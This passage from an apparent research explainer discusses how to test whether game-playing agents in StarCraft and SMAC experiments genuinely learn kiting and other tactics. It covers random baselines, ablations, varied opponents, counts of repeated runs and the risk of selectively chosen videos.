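| Kiter in the trace | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Only flees | 0% | Never reloads | 100% |
| Walks up, then stands and shoots | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks at random from attacking and four directions | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Same mix of actions as the kiter, in random order | 20% | 60% | 60% |

Counting only the steps away from the enemy would give the fleeing agent the highest score. The agent that picks evenly from five actions is a weak comparison because it seldom backs away. The agent in the last row is a fairer one because it backs away on 60 percent of reloading steps, not far below the kiter. But it does the same when its weapon is ready, so it wastes most of its chances to fire. This agent has only about a 0.7 percent chance of attacking on at least four of its first five ready steps, so even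 this short trace is unlikely to be luck.

An agent can still get good percentages while ignoring whether its weapon is ready. Suppose it shoots at enemies farther away than 4 and runs from anything closer. The enemy gains ground during each shot, so most of the running happens during reloads. The marines that Peng and colleagues trained may have followed a rule like this, and the Nevada vultures may have swung in and out of range through inertia. To check, a researcher can compare what a unit does at the same distance when it can fire and when it can't. With an enemy at 3, a unit following the distance rule runs in both cases, while a unit that times its retreat to the reload runs only when it can't fire. The language model's program for three stalkers against five zealots would pass this test, because once five steps have gone by it shoots at any zealot in range, however close.

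The log should also include the damage the unit takes per shot it fires. A unit can follow the kiting pattern and still die if its stops are too long.

### Two attempts to measure other tactics

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) used counts of this kind for tactics other than kiting. Four defenders moved sideways along the bottom of a ten-lane board while an attacker sent units down the lanes. Both sides learned simultaneously over 500 episodes. Hill defined four tactics that a program could detect and compared trained agents with agents that acted at random, averaging over 100 runs.

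| Tactic | What the program counts | Trained: share of episodes | Random: share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | No two defenders share a lane for 5 steps | 92.6% | 0.837% |
| Focusing | At least three defenders share a lane for 2 steps | 81.4% | 0.548% |
| Flanking | The attacker places units near both edges within 2 steps | 94.0% | 10.3% |
| Tandem | The attacker places units in the same lane on consecutive steps | 98.2% | 6.73% |

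The trained agents' episodes lasted 83 steps on average and the random agents' only 19, so every tactic had more time to appear in the trained agents' episodes. Dividing Hill's average number of uses by episode length removes that advantage. Per step, the trained attacker still used tandem about 20 times as often as the random one, and flanking about nine times as often.

The random figure for spreading is harder to believe. Four defenders placed at random in ten lanes would all be in different lanes about half the time (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 / 10⁴ = 0.504). Even though the spread has to last five steps, far more than 1 percent of random episodes should qualify. The program may have applied a condition that the published definition leaves out.

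A count can also include cases that don't fit the tactic it is named for. Hill describes tandem as a tough unit shielding a dangerous one, but the program checks only the lane and the timing, so it would also count two equally weak units in a row. Counting every step back after a shot as kiting, even with no enemy nearby, would be the same mistake.

Wilson, King and Peterson (2021), in *Evolution of Combined Arms Tactics in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Teams*, took their definitions of combined arms from the US military instead. They evolved teams from three kinds of simulated robot. Tanks can see and shoot, scouts see far but have no weapon, and artillery shoots far but has no sensor. They then compared the evolved teams with two definitions. The Army defines combined arms as using different arms together to achieve more than they could separately or one after another. The Marine Corps defines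 it as using arms so that an enemy who counters one becomes more vulnerable to another.

Both definitions existed before the experiment, so Wilson and colleagues couldn't shape them to fit whatever evolved. But the definitions are broad, and the researchers judged by watching whether the agents' behavior matched them. They found matching tactics in all three scenarios, but gave no count and didn't check how often random teams would match.

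Some teams were almost certain to fit the Army's definition. Artillery can't find a target and scouts can't damage one, so any winning team of scouts and artillery fits it. The best defenders of a target zone consistently evolved into one scout and four artillery robots, which is more informative because teams with tanks could have evolved instead. Tanks can fight alone, so a mixed team of tanks and artillery could be tested properly by replacing the artillery with more tanks and seeing whether the team does worse.

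### Taking away the reasons to kite

That kind of replacement is useful for kiting as well. Good percentages show that an agent moves like a kiter, but not that the movement helps it. To test this, researchers have to change something that kiting depends on and write down beforehand what they expect to happen. They can put a finished agent in the new conditions to learn what it relies on, or train a new agent there to learn whether the search still favors kiting.

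Speed is the obvious thing to change. The table shows how many shots one vulture fires before the zealot reaches it, based on the vulture and zealot figures from the first section, with stops of 0.25.

| Speeds | Standing still | Kiting |
|---|---|---|
| Vulture 4.96, zealot 3.15 | 2 | No limit |
| Both 3.15 | 2 | 6 |
| Vulture 3.15, zealot 4.96 | 1 | 2 |

Kiting is much less valuable at equal speeds, but it still gains four extra shots, so a newly trained agent might well retreat anyway. Swapped speeds are a better test because kiting then gains only one shot. If the search finds kiting because it gives an advantage, agents trained at the swapped speeds should back away during reloads much less often. They may still do it sometimes, since running has no downside for the vulture in this calculation.

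Blocking the agent's retreat is a more useful test than swapping its speed with the enemy's and watching whether it still retreats. A finished agent will probably retreat at any speed, because it never had a reason to learn anything else. The test program makes the agent stand still whenever it tries to back away during a reload. At the normal speeds, this should make the agent take far more damage. If it doesn't, something else was protecting the agent, such as a teammate that drew the enemy away. At the swapped speeds, blocking the retreat should matter much less.

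Researchers can test where the timing comes from by holding the cooldown input at a fixed value. The invented network in the section on neural networks attacks when n − 5τ is above zero, where n is the share of zealots in range and τ is the fraction of the cooldown that remains. If τ is stuck at 0, the vulture attacks whenever any zealot is in range, so it stands and shoots. If τ is stuck at 1, the vulture never attacks, because n can't exceed 1. If a real network kept kiting with a stuck input, its timing would have to come from somewhere else. One possible source is the network's own previous choice between attacking and moving, which Gajurel and colleagues' networks also received as an input.

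Researchers can also double the actual reload time instead of changing the input. An agent that reads its cooldown should then stay away for longer, while one that swings in and out through inertia should keep its old rhythm. The language model's program for five zealots, which only counts steps, would try to fire too early.

Changing the fitness function gives two more predictions. If kiting serves to keep the vultures alive long enough to shoot, it should persist when the function counts only the damage they do and not their remaining health. Stalkers learned to kite under SMAC's standard reward, which has no penalty for taking damage. If the function counts only the vultures' own health, stopping to shoot adds risk without improving the score, so the percentage of ready steps spent attacking should fall sharply.

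An agent may fail to learn under a new score because a first win is hard to find, so the failure doesn't show what kiting is for. QMIX, for example, never won on the kiting map when Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the final result. Researchers can avoid this confusion by taking an agent that already kites and continuing its training under the new score.

### Does the agent react to the enemy at all?

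If every fight starts the same way and the enemy follows a script, agents can get perfect percentages by memorising a sequence of moves. *SMACv2* describes agents that received only the time step and their own ID numbers. When both were trained with MAPPO, these blind teams did as well as sighted teams on maps such as 2s3z and 3s5z, where both sides have the same mix of stalkers and zealots. Blind teams failed on four maps, but 3s_vs_5z, the map built around kiting, isn't one of them.

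These teams still had some information about the enemy's distance, because the researchers left in place SMAC's list of the actions each agent can currently take. The list includes an attack on a zealot only when that zealot is within shooting range. A stalker that attacked whenever the list allowed it, and otherwise chose its moves based only on the time elapsed, would therefore still react to the enemy's distance when it matters most for kiting.

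In a second experiment, the researchers trained QMIX normally and then trained another network to reproduce its estimates of future reward. They gave this second network only the time step, with no information about the units. On 3s_vs_5z, its typical error was 3.7 percent of the average estimate. The error was 7.8 percent on corridor, where six zealots have to block a passage against 24 zerglings, and 21 percent on 5m_vs_6m, where five marines face six.

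So battles on the kiting map run to a very regular schedule, but the stalkers may not be following one from memory. A clock could also predict the prospects of a team that watches the zealots closely but wins in nearly the same way each time. The blind teams' wins are better evidence of memorised play, even though those teams still received the list of legal actions.

The new benchmark randomises starting positions in two ways. In some battles, the agents' units appear at random on one side of the map and the enemies mirror them on the other. In the rest, the agents start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. The unit types also vary. Under these conditions, blind teams learned no good policy on any map, including maps where QMIX and MAPPO won often.

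Random starts deal well with the memorisation problem, but random unit types make the benchmark less useful for studying kiting. Many of its battles give neither side a reason to kite, so a high win rate is weak evidence of kiting. A better test would keep three stalkers against five zealots and vary only where they start.

An easier check is to record a stalker's orders in one battle and replay them in a second, with the zealots moved slightly to one side. The live agent also fights the second battle. If it does much better than the recording, it must be using its observations, but if it does no better, it probably isn't reacting.

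### Changing the enemy

Random starting positions don't change how the enemy behaves, so its behaviour has to be varied as well. SMAC's difficulty setting is not a dependable way to do this. Michalski and colleagues ran random agents on three SMAC maps at various difficulty levels, using the same random seed each time. The enemies behaved identically, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. The researchers then removed the computer player from the game and concluded that StarCraft's AI almost certainly never gives these enemies any orders.

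*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, a 2026 paper on generating training tasks, appears to contradict this. It reports that learning agents found difficulty 5 significantly harder than difficulty 7, and suggests that the levels suit human players better than trained agents. Both results could be right if the computer player controls the enemies on some maps but not others. Anyone who uses the difficulty setting as a test should first check that it changes what the enemies do.

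Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, argue that SMAC's default opponent varies too little, so algorithms overfit to it and exploit it. Their extension lets researchers edit the enemy's script, mix several scripts at random, or have a learning team control the enemy. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* later used the extension for battles with mixed opponents, including the kiting map, where three stalkers fight five zealots.

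An earlier thesis from the Nevada laboratory shows how much a tactic can depend on its opponent. Oberberger (2010), in *Evolving Potential Fields to Direct Tactics in Real Time Strategy Games*, evolved potential fields for six vehicles that fought six identical ones. Neither side was faster or had longer range, so this wasn't kiting, but the fields had the same mathematical form as those that later steered the vultures. One tactic evolved against enemies that stood still and returned fire. These are its scores in three recorded fights, on a scale from −1 to 1.

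| Test of the same tactic | Score |
|---|---|
| Training layout, stationary enemy | 0.894 |
| New layout, stationary enemy | 0.619 |
| Moving enemy with hand-set fields | 0.447 |

The tactic still won all three fights, though it lost half its vehicles in the last. Each row records only one fight, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little, but Oberberger found the same problem in a whole population. Its best members beat the moving enemy by a smaller margin than the enemy they had trained against, and most of the others couldn't beat the moving enemy.

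Oberberger's remedy was to evolve two populations against each other, a method called coevolution. In each round, each population faced a stationary enemy and five opponents from the other population: the latest champion, three opponents it had already met, and one drawn at random from earlier rounds. Scores in coevolution don't measure progress, because a population can improve and still score lower against stronger opponents. Oberberger therefore tested the best tactic from each round against three outside opponents in a previously unused layout, and the results improved over time.

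*Co-evolving Real-Time Strategy Game Micro* coevolved five vultures against 25 zealots. The vultures had a coded kiting routine, so the experiment can't show that the agents discovered the tactic. The zealots learned to counter it by herding the vultures into a corner. The evolved vultures did about as well in a line formation as in the circular one they had trained in, but they did badly from random positions, so varied opponents evidently don't make up for a lack of varied layouts.

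To test the opponent's role, Hill also trained defenders against a random attacker. They survived for 216 steps on average, compared with 83 against a learning attacker, but they spread out in only 13.2 percent of episodes. Hill concludes that the tactics came from both sides adapting to each other. However, the defenders trained against the random attacker seem to have faced it in the counted episodes too, and it may have given them little reason to spread out. Testing both groups of defenders against the same attacker would show which group had learned the tactic.

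Newer work gives researchers more control over the enemy. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) adapts SMAC so that both teams can learn at once. *SLICR* (2026) trains enemy teams with QMIX and other algorithms, then uses the frozen teams as opponents. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the battle the same and adjusts several aspects of the enemy's behaviour separately.

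Tests for kiting would work best if they changed one thing at a time, so that researchers could stop the zealots from chasing and leave everything else the same. A stalker that has learned to retreat from danger should then retreat less, because it can stand at the edge of its range and shoot. If it keeps running back and forth, it has learned a rhythm that works against pursuers but that it repeats even when nothing is chasing it. Zealots that split up and approach from several sides would test for the opposite weakness, reacting only to the nearest pursuer, because a stalker that does this will back into the others.

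### How many runs, and who picked the video

To measure how reliably evolution or learning produces kiting, researchers have to repeat the whole search and report how many runs pass a test they chose in advance. Testing one controller in a thousand fights measures only that controller's reliability. Ten successes in ten searches would be good evidence that the search is reliable, because if only three quarters of searches produced kiting, ten in a row would happen about 6 percent of the time.

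If kiting appears in every run, the algorithm may be strong, or the units and the scoring may leave little else worth finding. Cowan (2021), in *Strategies for Evolving Diverse and Effective Behaviours in Pursuit Domains*, observes that evolution tends to find and overuse the same behaviours even across separate runs. Cowan added a reward for behaving differently from other solutions, based on four measurements of behaviour. A similar reward in a kiting experiment could show whether other tactics score equally well.

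Videos can also mislead if they are selected because they look convincing. If an agent that doesn't kite produces a convincing sequence by chance in 5 percent of its fights, someone who watches 20 fights has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one. Researchers can avoid this problem by picking the fights at random before watching any. They could also mix in clips of agents that flee or act at random, and ask viewers who don't know which is which to pick out the kiters.

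Oberberger published 16 videos, including failures such as vehicles crashing into their own teammates, but the behaviors were labeled after the fights. The notes on one video describe "a bit of deception" in which some vehicles drew fire while others swarmed in. Some vehicles did draw fire, but "deception" suggests a plan, which the recording can't establish. The controller was 24 numbers that set pushes and pulls between vehicles, and nothing in it represented what an opponent might believe.

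Other labels in the same notes are easier to test. For example, Oberberger writes that some tactics protected damaged vehicles. Each vehicle has one set of fields for full health and another for zero health, and blends the two as it takes damage. If a researcher replaced the zero-health set with the full-health one, damaged vehicles would behave exactly like healthy ones. If damaged vehicles survived just as often after the change, the label would be wrong.

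Hill's definitions have a milder version of the same weakness. Hill wrote them to measure behaviour already seen in the trained agents, so a high count was likely. Hill could easily have written the definitions after watching 50 of the 100 runs, then counted the behaviour in the other 50.
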